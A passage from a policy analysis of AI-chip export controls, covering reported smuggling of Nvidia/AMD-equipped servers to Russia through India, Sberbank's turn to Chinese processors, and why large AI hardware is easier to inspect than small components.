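Smuggling has probably added more than that. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, between April and August. Each holds eight Nvidia or AMD AI chips, so the total would be nearly 9,000. That is about 0.5% of the number in China, but more than four times the number needed to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in two months. The dates match the spike in India's exports, so exports may have fallen that September partly because the order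 was complete.

In May 2026 German Gref, the head of Russia's state-controlled Sberbank, said the bank intended to run its GigaChat models on Chinese processors (www1.ru, *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"*, 2026). The most likely choice is Huawei's Ascend 950, but Sberbank would have to compete for it with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. For now the bank uses a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese chips and Russian hardware (Tom's Hardware, *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*).

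The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames Russia's widening technological gap not only on problems getting chips but also on the war and the emigration of huge numbers of specialists. One founder of the Russian internet company Yandex, for example, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that sells AI computing power to Microsoft.

### From small parts to large AI chips

Smuggling of large AI chips should be easier to stop than smuggling of transistors. TechRadar cites an investigation that counted nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods to Russia in 2022–24, worth close to $4 billion, an average of about $5,000 each. One of the Dell servers cost around $270,000. Few companies make such servers, and a buyer needs a building with enough power and cooling to run them. Inspectors with time for only a few hundred visits could therefore check a much larger share of the server trade than of the transistor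 trade.

Leaks also weaken chip controls less when the buyer needs huge numbers of chips. A missile needs one Jetson module, so a few thousand smuggled modules can supply a whole production line. A frontier AI training run needs 100,000 chips or more. Controls that cut imports by a third or a half left Russia with enough parts for its drones, but the same cut would leave a Chinese developer without a third or a half of the imported computing power it wanted.

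Still, the Indian shipments show that even expensive, bulky goods aren't always detected in time. AI servers worth $300 million reached Russia, the most heavily sanctioned large economy, within five months, and the public learned of it only after they had arrived. The same small staff at BIS also has to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, where the chips have already arrived once they reach Hong Kong.
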